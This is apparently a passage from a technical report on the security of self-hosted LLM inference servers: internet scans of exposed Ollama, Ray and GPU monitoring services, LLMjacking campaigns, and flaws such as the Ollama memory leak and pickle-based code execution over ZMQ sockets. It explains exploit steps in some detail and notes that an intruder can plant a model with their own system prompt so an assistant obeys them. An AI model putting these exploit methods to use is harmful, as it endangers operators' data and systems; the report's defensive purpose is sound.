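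3. The cloud provider's firewall still keeps strangers out, so she adds a rule for the port. A rule that admits only the office's addresses would be safe, but one that admits every address also works from home.

The model now works as she hoped, and nothing warns her that it works for everyone else too.

Ollama has no login by default, but on an ordinary installation the server is public only if the operator makes it so. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes Ollama as publicly exposed by default, which is true only of the missing login.

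### What the scans counted

Hou and colleagues searched FOFA, a search engine that indexes internet services, for the typical ports and page titles of 15 AI products, then sent requests without a login to a sample of each product's servers. SentinelLABS and Censys looked only for Ollama, but did so for 293 days. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, collected addresses with names such as "ai" or "llm" from public logs of web certificates. He works for Intruder, a company that sells security scanning, and The Hacker News published a version of his article in May 2026 as *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services*.

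Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025) describes a smaller search by Cisco. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a count by Mysterium VPN. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* covers scans by the security company Lava.

| Source | Date | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
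| Hou and colleagues | 20 April 2025 | 320,102 services, including 155,423 Ollama servers |
| Tailscale, on Cisco | September 2025 | Just over 1,100 Ollama servers, about 20% with models anyone could use |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries, about 23,000 of them persistent |
| Marr | May 2026 | Over 5,200 Ollama servers, 1,652 of which answered without a login |
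| Help Net Security, on Lava | March to May 2026 | Over 2,000 GPU monitoring services, reporting over 12,000 GPUs |
| Paganini, on Mysterium VPN | September 2026 | 36,769 AI endpoints, 2% behind an HTTP login |

The Ollama counts run from about 1,100 to 175,000, mostly because the researchers counted different things. SentinelLABS counted every address it saw in almost ten months, including the 36% it saw only once. It saw 13% of the hosts more than 100 times, which gives the 23,000 persistent hosts (0.13 × 175,108 ≈ 22,800). Many of the others were probably home computers that run Ollama now and then. Home connections also change address, so the same computer may appear several times.

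A scan can count more exposed services than there are machines. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 "instances" under one domain name that came from two IP addresses. Security companies also run decoy servers that imitate Ollama to record attacks, and a scan may include those.

### How many of them let strangers in

A server that a scanner can find may still reject requests. When Hou and colleagues sent requests without a login, 309 of 384 sampled Ollama servers (80%) responded to at least some of them, but only 10 of 362 vLLM servers did. Of the Ollama servers, 57% responded to requests to generate text. Marr sent the word "Hello" to servers that listed a model, and 31% replied.

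If 31% to 57% of SentinelLABS's persistent hosts would answer a prompt, strangers can use about 7,000 to 13,000 Ollama servers on a typical day. This estimate is rough because the rates come from other samples, but it is far below the figure in TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide*, which describes all 175,000 as lacking authentication. SentinelLABS says only that the persistent hosts "often" lack it.

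Mysterium VPN's 2% figure covers only logins at the HTTP level. Many products, such as the chat interface Open WebUI, have their own login page or check a key inside the application, so the other 98% can't all be open.

Most of these counts come from companies that sell to customers worried about exposed servers. Marr writes that AI infrastructure is worse secured than any other software his team has investigated, but he gives no figures for the other software. He also says the share of open Ollama servers is rising, citing Cisco's figure of 18% in September 2025 and his own of 31%. Cisco picked its servers from a search engine and Marr picked his by name, so the figures don't establish a trend. Hou and colleagues, who work at a university and have less to gain from a large number, support the claim that many Ollama servers accept requests from strangers.

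SentinelLABS places 32% of the Ollama hosts with the largest cloud providers and another 32% on telecom and home networks. It couldn't identify the kind of network for 16%. A company like the insurer is more likely to expose a forgotten test server at a large cloud provider than its main assistant.

### Monitoring services that describe the hardware

The insurer's GPU nodes probably run NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter, a small program that publishes each GPU's model, temperature, memory use and errors for monitoring software. According to Help Net Security, all the exporters Lava found responded over unencrypted HTTP without a login. Each GPU reports a unique ID, so the 12,000 GPU figure should be more reliable than a count of addresses. Lava's $100 million estimate is the value of that hardware, not anyone's loss.

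Lava also found 12,096 public copies of Node Exporter, which reports data about the server that houses the GPUs, on machines with the fast network adapters that AI clusters use. One of them revealed the server's model, operating system version and firmware. Reading a GPU's temperature does no harm in itself, but an attacker can compare these server details with lists of known flaws and can tell from the GPU activity which machines are worth attacking.

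About a quarter of the GPU exporters also exposed a debugging function. Enough simultaneous requests to this function can exhaust the exporter's memory and crash it, and may slow other work on the same machine. An outsider can trigger the crash only if the exporter is reachable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 8.2. NVIDIA has turned the function off by default in current versions.

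Responsibility for closing these ports isn't always clear. Lava traced 71 of the GPU exporters to the cloud company Voltage Park. Voltage Park replied that its customers had installed all of them, and it contacted those customers. The insurer shouldn't assume that a GPU provider has blocked internet access to a monitoring service that the insurer's own engineers started.

The servers themselves can be reachable too. Techzine's *Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers* reports another Lava scan that found 36,872 *baseboard management controllers*, small computers that let administrators control a server remotely. More than 24,000 of them would give a stranger enough data to guess passwords offline. The count covers all kinds of servers, and Techzine doesn't say how many run AI.

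### What an intruder gets from an open server

The simplest gain for an attacker is free use of a model. The owner pays for the electricity and GPUs, or for the tokens if the server passes requests on to a commercial provider. Marr counted 518 models on open servers that passed requests on to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others.

An intruder may also be able to change or copy the models. Ollama has functions for listing, downloading, uploading and deleting them, and Hou and colleagues got responses to the upload function on 54% of their sample and to the delete function on 28%, though a response doesn't prove that the operation would have succeeded. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter article, adds that an intruder can create a new model on the server with their own system prompt. If the insurer's assistant used that model, it would follow the intruder's instructions,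 and the operator wouldn't notice without checking.

Prompts are harder to get from Ollama itself because, according to Marr, it doesn't store messages, though a flaw such as a memory leak can still expose them. Programs used with Ollama often do store them. Marr found an open chat interface that showed a user's whole history, and others that displayed their owners' API keys.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three companies that host models for others. OpenRouter, which routes customers' requests to such companies, then removed 125 endpoints from its Zero Data Retention option. The thefts show that attackers want prompts, but not that the three companies had left a server open.

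SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most serious risk, and over 48% of the hosts it studied advertised it. This figure probably overstates the danger, because a host advertises tool calling when its model can write a request to use a tool. Another program has to carry out the request, and an Ollama server may not be connected to one. The risk is more concrete on agent platforms, where the tools are already in place. Marr found that 92 of more than 2,650 installations of one such platform, Flowise, were open. Flowise hid the stored passwords from visitors, but a visitor could still have used the tools that relied on them.

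Intruders sometimes take over the whole machine. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that Cybernews researchers found 98 Open WebUI servers that required no login, 45 of which were already running malware that mined cryptocurrency or stole credentials. The article's summary says another 33 showed signs of compromise, but its text mentions only configuration conflicts and system errors on those servers, so 45 is the safer number.

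An LLM gateway can be open even though it has a login. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the internet and that 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key. That key exposed the owner's provider keys, and in Wiz's tests it also gave a way into cloud accounts. The insurer could lose the same keys that the malicious LiteLLM packages were built to steal if its gateway accepted the example key.

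### Who is looking for open models

LLMjacking has become a business. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe an operation they recorded with decoy servers in December 2025 and January 2026. Bots searched the internet for AI endpoints. Two to eight hours after an endpoint appeared in public scan results, other machines tested it with placeholder keys and checked which models it offered and how well they answered. Cohen and Fogel link the testing machines to silver.inc, a website that sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price.

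Shared infrastructure and timing are decent evidence linking the testing machines to the website. Cohen and Fogel don't report tracing a paying customer's request to a particular victim's server, so it's less clear how much of what silver.inc sold came from open servers rather than stolen keys or some other source. They work for Pillar Security, which sells protection against this kind of abuse.

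Cohen and Fogel counted 35,000 "attack sessions", or 972 a day. But a session can be a single harmless question, and by late January 60% of the traffic came from a separate party looking for MCP servers. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a standard way of connecting models to tools and data, so an open MCP server may give direct access to a company's files or databases. Cohen and Fogel describe the search for MCP servers as reconnaissance and don't report a break-in.

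GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* gives a better idea of how much of the probing is criminal. GreyNoise, which records internet scanning, ran decoy Ollama servers from October 2025 to January 2026, logged 91,403 sessions and identified two campaigns among them.

One campaign used 62 IP addresses in 27 countries to try to make the decoys contact an outside server, in part through Ollama's function for downloading models. GreyNoise thinks the people behind it were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, because they used a standard testing service to check whether the decoys had made contact.

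The other campaign produced 80,469 sessions, 88% of the total, from two addresses in eleven days. It sent prompts as simple as "hi" to more than 73 models, apparently to find misconfigured proxies that would give access to commercial models. GreyNoise attributes it to a professional attacker because both addresses had a history of exploiting known vulnerabilities.

Most of the probing sessions came from an apparently criminal source, but 62 of the 64 addresses in the two campaigns probably belonged to researchers. GreyNoise does not report that either campaign did more than test the decoys. The two datasets also overlap, since one of GreyNoise's two busy addresses lies in the range that Cohen and Fogel connect with silver.inc. Adding the 35,000 sessions to the 91,403 would therefore count some of the same people twice.

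Decoys can't show how many real servers attackers have used. The only evidence of such use is individual cases, such as one that the security company Sysdig observed on 12 June 2026. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers abuse exposed Ollama servers to power autonomous hacking tools*, an attacker used a stranger's open Ollama server to make decisions for a program that looked for vulnerable services and tried to break into them. The owner of such a server pays for the computing used in the attack, and investigators may trace the attack to the owner first.

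### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

An open inference server mostly lets strangers query a model, but an open *Ray* cluster lets them run code on its machines. Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many computers, and AI teams use it to prepare data, train models and serve them. Users submit their own programs, called jobs, through an interface that has no login by design, so anyone who can reach it can submit one.

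In March 2024, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were exploiting open Ray clusters in a campaign it called ShadowRay. In November 2025, Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* described a second wave, in which attackers submitted jobs that explored the cluster and started mining cryptocurrency on it. According to OffSeq's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Unpatched Ray Flaw to Build Self-Spreading GPU Cryptomining Botnet*, the jobs also scheduled regular malware updates, searched for other open Ray clusters and submitted themselves to those clusters.

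The attackers used Ray's intended features at every step. After GitLab removed their repository on 5 November, they moved to GitHub within five days. FastNetMon's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) emphasises that the hijacked clusters could also flood other sites with traffic.

The number of open Ray installations is uncertain. eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* quotes Oligo as saying that more than 230,000 Ray servers were on the internet, compared with a few thousand during the first campaign. FastNetMon reports this as 230,000 clusters, a much larger claim because one cluster can contain many servers. The increase, in under two years, may partly reflect a different search or decoys. Hou and colleagues found only 365 installations of Ray Serve, the part of Ray that answers requests to models, in April 2025, but they didn't search for the job interface.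 These counts don't measure how many machines the attackers took over.

Ray's missing login is listed as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers disagree with that classification. According to OffSeq, the flaw went unpatched because the maintainers believe people should run Ray only in isolated, trusted networks and rely on the network to keep strangers out. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, responded to the attacks with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet.

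### Whether a login should be on by default

Ray's maintainers reasonably argue that a job system exists to run whatever its users send, so a login would limit who can send code without making the code safe. In a closed network, the programs that connect to Ray all belong to the same company, and giving each one a password takes work. Ollama's design is based on a similar assumption, but its trusted zone is a single computer.

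Critics reply that the assumption often fails. Hou and colleagues want AI products to be secure by default, and Marr complains that many projects log new users straight into an administrator account with no password. One careless firewall rule can also defeat a network boundary, and the boundary does nothing against an intruder who already controls a neighbouring pod.

Marr's own scan is the best evidence in this dispute because he used one method for all the products. Open WebUI requires a login unless the operator turns it off, and only 24 of more than 12,000 installations (0.2%) were open. Ollama has no login, and 31% of its servers responded. Hou and colleagues found the same contrast, with responses from 2 of 381 Open WebUI servers and 309 of 384 Ollama servers. Different kinds of people run the two products, and someone setting up a chat site for colleagues is likely to think about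 accounts. But that alone can't easily explain a difference of over a hundredfold, so requiring a login by default probably matters a great deal.

However, a login protects a service only if it keeps strangers out. The LiteLLM gateways with the example key had a login, and Cybernews found over 2,000 Open WebUI servers that let any visitor register an account. Marr suggests having the installer generate a password for each installation, which would have prevented the LiteLLM problem with almost no inconvenience to users.

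The insurer can use both protections by having its servers listen only on the internal network and placing a proxy that requires a key in front of them. Finding forgotten servers, such as one an engineer started for a test last spring, is harder. Yang and colleagues point out that the databases many scanners use to recognise software have few entries for AI products, and that web scanners mostly look for flaws other than a missing login. The insurer should therefore list its public addresses and try them from outside, without a key, to see whether a model responds.

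## Flaws in inference servers that a request can trigger

Even if the insurer closes its forgotten test servers and requires a login for the rest, claims handlers and any program with a valid key can still send requests. The inference server has to interpret every request it receives, and a bug in the code that does this can let a single request crash the server, expose other users' text or run the sender's code.

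### What the server has to interpret

A chat request contains text and settings, such as how many alternative answers to generate. Models that accept images or video need decoders for those formats. Some servers also accept *embeddings*, lists of numbers that the sender has already computed from text or images. A sender can also specify the answer's format with a schema or a *regular expression*, a pattern that the answer must match, and the server turns it into rules for choosing tokens. Ollama also accepts whole model files.

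Servers such as vLLM are written largely in Python, which stops with an error if a program reads beyond the end of a list. But much of the heavy computation runs in *native code*, usually C or C++, which doesn't check this automatically. Native code that reads too far reads whatever is stored next in memory. If it writes too far, it can overwrite other data, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use that to take control of the program.

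### Bleeding Llama

In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, that lets a stranger copy parts of the server's memory. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 9.1.

Ollama lets users upload a GGUF file and create a new model from it, quantising the weights on the way. The file's header gives the shape of each tensor, and multiplying the dimensions gives the number of values it should contain. Ollama used this number to decide how much to convert but never checked whether the file held that much data. With invented numbers, the flaw works like this:

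1. An attacker uploads a file that declares 500,000 values of two bytes each, or 1,000,000 bytes. It actually contains 1,000 values, or 2,000 bytes.
2. Ollama loads the 2,000 bytes into memory and starts converting them. After 1,000 values it reaches the end of the real data and keeps going.
3. It reads the next 998,000 bytes from neighbouring memory and converts them as if they were weights.
4. It saves all 500,000 values as a new model, 99.8% of which is other people's data.

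Quantising normally discards detail, which would garble the stolen data. The attacker avoids this by requesting a more precise number format, so the original bytes can be recovered exactly.

Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that reads past the end of a buffer. The code for this conversion used Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses that check.

The stolen bytes come from the *heap*, the part of memory where a running program keeps data it is working on. In Cyera's demonstration, three people were chatting with a model on the same server. The leaked memory contained users' prompts, system prompts and the server's environment variables, which often include passwords and API keys. If programmers had connected a coding assistant to the server, the memory could also contain files the assistant had read.

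The attacker still has to get the new model off the server. Ollama can upload models to a registry so that others can use them. It didn't restrict the destination, so the attacker could make the server send the file to their own machine. The whole attack took three requests, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that neither the creation function nor the upload function requires a login. A firewall rule that stopped the server from opening connections to the internet would have blocked the upload.

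Cyera's estimate of 300,000 exposed servers probably overstates the danger, as other counts of Ollama servers do.

### Running code through an image

A memory leak can also be one step in a larger attack, because it can reveal where a program's data is stored. Operating systems place that data at random addresses each time the program starts, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't otherwise know which addresses to target.

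Action1's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an attack on vLLM that combines two flaws. A malformed image makes the server reveal heap addresses, and the attacker then uses a flaw in a JPEG 2000 decoder to write past the end of a block of memory. The leak alone reveals little of value, and the decoder flaw alone would probably just crash the server. Together they can let the attacker run code, which explains the severity score of 9.8. The decoder belongs to OpenCV and FFmpeg, widely used image and video software, so vLLM's programmers could have missed its flaw even if they had reviewed all their own code. vLLM fixed the problem in version 0.14.1.

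*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller et al., 2026) cites two other recent flaws that allow code execution. In SGLang, a chat template inside a GGUF file could run code (CVE-2026-5760). In vLLM, an attacker could bypass the `trust_remote_code` setting (CVE-2026-27893). Both appear to require the operator to load a model from the attacker, so the insurer's checks on model files would protect against them better than a prompt filter.

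### Requests that exhaust the server

Attackers can stop a server more easily than they can take it over. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports that someone without a login could fill a vLLM server's memory through its support for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that process images (CVE-2026-116177). The flaw affects versions 0.10.2 through the last 0.24 release.

An earlier vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-34756, let one request use excessive memory because the server didn't limit how many alternative answers a sender could ask for. According to NixOS, a Linux distribution that tracks vulnerabilities, vLLM copied the request once per answer before it reached the scheduler. If each copy took 5 KB, a request for ten million answers would need 50 GB. The copying also blocked the loop that handles everyone else's requests. According to vLLM's advisory, reproduced in the open-source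 vulnerability database OSV (2026), planning for more hardware capacity doesn't prevent this.

Many other parts of a request have triggered similar problems. The table uses entries from OSV, Vulners' *CVE-2026-44222 vLLM*, Lutra Security's *vLLM* (2026) and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*.

| Part of the request | What went wrong in vLLM | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video frames | The server decoded thousands of frames into memory without a limit (CVE-2026-5497) | OSV |
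| Ordinary text | The server read text that spelled out special tokens as control signals for images or video (CVE-2026-44222) | Vulners |
| Options for the chat template | A user could override a setting that the server should have fixed (CVE-2025-62426) | OSV |
| Token numbers to convert back into text | The server processed them before applying its size limits (CVE-2026-71486) | Lutra Security |
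| Several overlapping requests | A certain combination produced an invalid token and crashed the engine for all users (CVE-2026-54234) | Red Hat |

Regular expressions can also stall a server, because some patterns take an extremely long time to process. NixOS's *vLLM* describes a pattern that does this through one of the libraries vLLM uses to enforce output formats. It calls the flaw a "missed sibling" of an earlier one, so the earlier fix evidently didn't cover every way of causing the same problem.

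OffSeq's *InternLM LMDeploy 0.9.0 through 0.18.0 contains an unbounded resource allocation vulnerability* (2026) reports the same weakness in another inference engine, LMDeploy, where outsiders can exhaust a proxy's memory. This flaw scores 7.5, while the vLLM flaw involving the number of answers scores 6.5. Both score lower than Bleeding Llama because the attacker steals nothing, but a crash on a shared server interrupts everyone's work until the model reloads.

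Requiring a login doesn't solve the problem, because the flaws involving template options and token numbers were described as exploitable by logged-in users. At the insurer, that could mean any claims handler or a thief with one handler's password.

### What ordinary bug reports show

CVEs cover only flaws that someone has recognised as security problems. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* classifies 929 ordinary bugs from llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM by hand. It took a random sample of 958 from 2,488 closed bug reports collected from GitHub up to December 2024, then removed those that weren't really bugs. The symptoms add up to 932 because a few bugs had more than one.

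| Symptom | Bugs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | 603 | 65% |
| Wrong output | 122 | 13% |
| A feature doesn't work | 107 | 11% |
| Abnormal speed or resource use | 53 | 6% |
| Hang | 35 | 4% |
| Silent error | 12 | 1% |

The 28 root causes identified in the study fall into five groups. Faulty implementation of functions accounted for 41% of cases, incompatible hardware or software for 29%, and configuration problems for 23%. Problems with input and output handling accounted for 4%, as did problems with managing memory and other resources.

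Most of these bugs are useless to an attacker. About 29% appeared while people were installing the engine or converting a model, before the engine had received any requests. Only ten involved a failure to parse or check a request properly. In one, a malformed setting made llama.cpp hang. The study doesn't estimate how many of the bugs someone could exploit.

The sample also depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Bleeding Llama produces no error message, so a victim would have had nothing to report. The count of 12 silent errors is therefore probably a poor guide to how many such bugs exist.

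### Fuzzing with overlapping requests

*Fuzzing* means sending a program many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Many fuzzers change one input at a time and look for crashes. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests what happens when valid requests overlap.

GRIEF's input is a *trace*, a timed list of events such as sending a request, cancelling it or disconnecting. It works in three steps:

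1. It changes an existing trace by shifting the timing, adding or removing events, or joining parts of two traces.
2. It runs the trace on a live server, records response times, memory use and KV cache activity, and keeps traces that produce unusual results.
3. It replays suspicious traces with random sampling switched off and checks whether the answers change.

A changed answer doesn't always mean a fault, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. GRIEF therefore finds the first position where the original and replayed answers differ and calculates Δ = L(y′) − L(y), where y is the original token, y′ is the replayed token and L is the log-probability in the replay. If y is among the most likely tokens in the replay and Δ is very small, GRIEF dismisses the difference. Otherwise it reports a fault.

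The researchers ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each, using a small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. The engines' developers confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. The breakdown by type adds up to only 13, eight in vLLM and five in SGLang. Seven of these let one request disturb the stored state of another, four slowed down other users, and two crashed or froze the server. A fuzzer that looked only for crashes and freezes would have missed the other 11.

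#### A wrong answer without an error

The researchers tested one KV cache fault, CVE-2026-7141, on school mathematics problems. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. In one problem, a woman receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party and 15 from her mother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87 in all ten trials. When the problem ran alongside the triggering request, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. The reasoning was fluent, and the server reported no error.

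The researchers describe some wrong values as copied from another user's request. Their follow-up test casts doubt on this as a general explanation, because the wrong answers stayed identical when they replaced the trigger with two unrelated texts. The attacker can apparently disturb another user's answer but can't choose the new answer or read that user's prompt. The CVE record, reproduced in AKAOMA's *CVE-2026-7141 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2026), rates the attack as complex and its impact as low. The impact rating may be too low for the insurer, since a claims handler who gets a plausible but wrong sum has no reason to check it.

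#### Slow servers and delayed crashes

In another test, eight clients used a vLLM server normally, and half of their requests received the first token within 12 milliseconds. A ninth client then sent valid requests of a certain shape, one at a time, for 47 minutes. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, typically after about 19 seconds. Speed returned to normal when the ninth client stopped.

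The ninth client's requests created extra work in a processor loop that serves all users, and the operating system kept interrupting that loop. The server stayed up and reported no errors, so a monitor that only checks whether the server is running would not have detected the problem.

GRIEF also found a crash in SGLang after about two minutes of testing. The trace contained 53 events and mixed requests for the base model and two adapters while the KV cache was nearly full. SGLang could handle each request separately. The crash came after other requests had succeeded, so the logs contained little evidence of the cause.

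The researchers got these results on their own servers and don't claim that an attacker can pick a particular victim. The attacks matter most where strangers share a server. GRIEF sends only valid requests, so it wouldn't have found Bleeding Llama, which a malformed model file triggers.

### Identifying the engine from its answers

An attacker who knows which engine is running can look up its flaws. Scanners often recognise an exposed server from its port or web page. The testing service Pentest-Tools offers remote detection of the image flaw described above on its page *vLLM 0.8.3*. If the server sits behind a gateway, the attacker may see only the model's answers.

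Wimbauer and colleagues showed that a model's answers can be enough to identify the inference engine and GPU running it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In one example, a calculation whose exact result is 1 gave 0.99999994 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.99999905 on another. Inference engines also order their calculations differently, and these small differences sometimes change a word in the answer. When the researchers asked the same model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, it favoured "no" on one combination of engine and GPU and "yes" on another.

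Researchers built 30 combinations from four engines, six versions of a core calculation called attention, and three GPU types. They sent each combination questions designed to expose differences between them, then trained a classifier on the answers. At temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest token, the classifier identified every component correctly. About 10 prompts were enough to identify the engine reliably, and as few as 113 were enough to identify all three components.

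At higher temperatures, which add randomness, the classifier identified the engine correctly 76–80% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The researchers repeated each prompt 50 times, but accuracy levelled off after 10 to 20 repetitions, so 113 prompts would require roughly 1,100 to 2,300 requests. Accuracy fell to 38–49% when the classifier had trained at a different temperature from the server's.

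The attacker also has to know the model and its system prompt and build copies of the likely systems to train on. Choosing a working exploit requires knowing the engine's version, and the researchers did not test whether the method can tell versions of the same engine apart. An attacker who already has an exploit could try it without fingerprinting the server first. Fingerprinting is therefore a modest extra risk for the insurer, and the researchers recommend limiting the number and length of requests as the easiest defence. Customers could also use the method to check whether a provider is running the hardware it promised.

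### Getting a fix into service

When an open-source project fixes a flaw, the change is public, so attackers can study it while operators are still deciding whether to upgrade.

Cyera reported the Bleeding Llama flaw to Ollama on 2 February 2026, and Ollama shared a proposed fix on 25 February. The CVE number didn't appear until 1 May, 65 days after the proposed fix. Ollama had asked Cyera to request the number, and MITRE, which runs the CVE programme, had not resolved the request by late April. Another company, Echo, then assigned the number within two days. According to Echo, as summarised in @IT's *「CVE採番が数カ月放置された」Ollamaの脆弱性が危ない“3つの理由” 30万台に影響か* (2026), Ollama didn't present the release containing the fix as a security update. Scanners couldn't flag the flaw either, because it had no CVE number.

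*Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reporting, describes what appears to be the same flaw under a different number, CVE-2026-5757. In the notice, published on 22 April, CERT/CC stated that no patch existed because it had been unable to reach Ollama. An operator who relied on this might not have tried upgrading. CERT/CC had first contacted Ollama on 9 February, after another researcher found the flaw with help from AI. Two people had therefore found it at about the same time, and an attacker could have too.

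Keeping up with vLLM's security fixes is difficult. Its *Release v0.28.0* contains 584 changes from 270 contributors, so a security fix is easy to overlook and an upgrade is more likely to break something. The fix for the Nemotron-VL flaw had probably been available for over two months when Ferris wrote about it on 26 October, because Lutra Security's entry of 17 August already mentions a fix in the later version 0.26.0. Another vLLM flaw already had a public exploit when OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) listed it in May.

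Companies that use a ready-made container image also have to wait for its supplier to add fixes. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02* contains vLLM 0.15.1, which fixes the image flaw but lacks the limit on the number of answers that vLLM added in version 0.19.0. NVD, the US national vulnerability database, lists the first builds of Red Hat's container images that the image flaw doesn't affect. If the build numbers are timestamps, as they appear to be, one image for OpenShift AI dates from 26 February and one for Red Hat's AI Inference Server from 25 June, 24 and 143 days after the flaw became public on 2 February. The later date could reflect a rebuild, in which case customers may have had a fix sooner.

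The image's size probably causes only a small part of the delay. Amazon's 9.7 GiB vLLM image would take about 83 seconds to download at one gigabit per second. The insurer then has to load the model and check that the new version still answers correctly. It also needs either a spare GPU to run both versions during the change or a period when the assistant is unavailable.

In the meantime, the insurer can reduce its exposure by having the gateway reject anything the assistant doesn't need, such as video, custom output patterns or requests for hundreds of answers. CERT/CC similarly recommends restricting or disabling model uploads. Filtering requests won't stop the faults that GRIEF found in combinations of ordinary requests, so the insurer has to install the fix for those.

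## Unprotected traffic between the parts of a serving system

The insurer's gateway can reject bad requests from claims handlers, but the programs behind it exchange messages that never pass through it. Many inference servers accept these messages from any program that can reach the right port. In several of them, a sender could run its own code on the server with a single message.

### Why one model needs several programs

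A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at two bytes per weight, too much for a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so the inference server splits the weights across several GPUs. It can give each GPU some of the model's layers, and each GPU then passes its results to the next. It can also give each GPU a slice of every layer, and the GPUs then combine partial results many times for every token. These results cross a network if the GPUs are in different machines. A scheduler also sends each worker control messages that specify which requests to process next. These messages are small, but a delay in delivering them leaves GPUs idle.

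The largest transfers happen when prefill and decode run on separate workers, because the KV cache has to move from one to the other. For each token of the prompt, its size in bytes is:

2 × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

The calculation includes a factor of 2 because the cache holds two sets of numbers, called keys and values. A 70-billion-weight model might have 80 layers and store 1,024 numbers per set in each layer for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 327,680 bytes per token, so a claim file of 10,000 tokens produces a cache of about 3.3 GB. Sending it over a 100-gigabit network takes about a quarter of a second. The second worker can't continue the answer until the data arrives, so programmers are reluctant to add anything that slows the transfer.

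Some deployments also keep the cache for later requests. LMCache, an open-source program that works under vLLM, stores pieces of the cache in ordinary memory, on local disks or in external storage such as Amazon's S3, according to SemiAnalysis' *LMCache*. LMCache's developers moved memory sharing between machines from experiment to production in January 2026, according to the project page.

LMCache finds each piece of stored results by a hash of the text that produced it. The hash identifies the text, so it can't be used to detect changes to the results. An intruder who can write to an unprotected store could presumably replace them, and the model would continue from the false results without reporting an error.

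### How a socket comes to run code

A *socket* is a program's end of a network connection. The most common fault in the links between workers works like this:

1. A worker opens a socket with the ZMQ messaging library and waits for instructions.
2. Any program that can reach the address connects, because the socket doesn't ask for a key or login.
3. The worker passes the bytes it receives to pickle, which can call functions while rebuilding an object.

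Python's ZMQ library makes this easy to do by accident, because its `recv_pyobj` function receives a message and unpickles it in one step.

LMDeploy's workers use `recv_pyobj` to receive each other's requests to free cache memory. According to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization*, the program checked that each message was of the expected type only after pickle had rebuilt it, by which time any code in the message had already run. The flaw affects versions from 0.9.2 up to, but not including, 0.16.0.

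### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which reported the ShadowRay attacks, found this fault in Meta's Llama Stack. They then found nearly identical code in other companies' inference servers. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* lists how each project had responded by November 2025.

| Project | Response |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's Llama Stack (CVE-2024-50050) | Replaced pickle with JSON, a text format for data |
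| vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254) | Added a check that the sender holds a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server (CVE-2025-60455) | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research framework | Left the flaw in place |

vLLM's response protects people who keep the default. An operator who had deliberately selected the old engine would still have run the flawed code.

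Oligo attributes the spread to programmers copying code. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", which is direct evidence of copying, and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traces the whole pattern to the flaw in Meta's framework. Oligo found that flaw before the others, but its examples of copying start with vLLM, and programmers could have chosen the same convenient function independently.

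Oligo demonstrated code execution on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server. It also found thousands of ZMQ sockets on the public internet by searching for the bytes that ZMQ sends when a connection opens. Those bytes don't show whether the program behind a socket uses pickle or is related to AI. Oligo says some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers but doesn't say how many.

The table shows cases that came after the publicity, from Orca Security's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities*, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026) and OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026). In each, an outsider who could reach the socket could run code without logging in.

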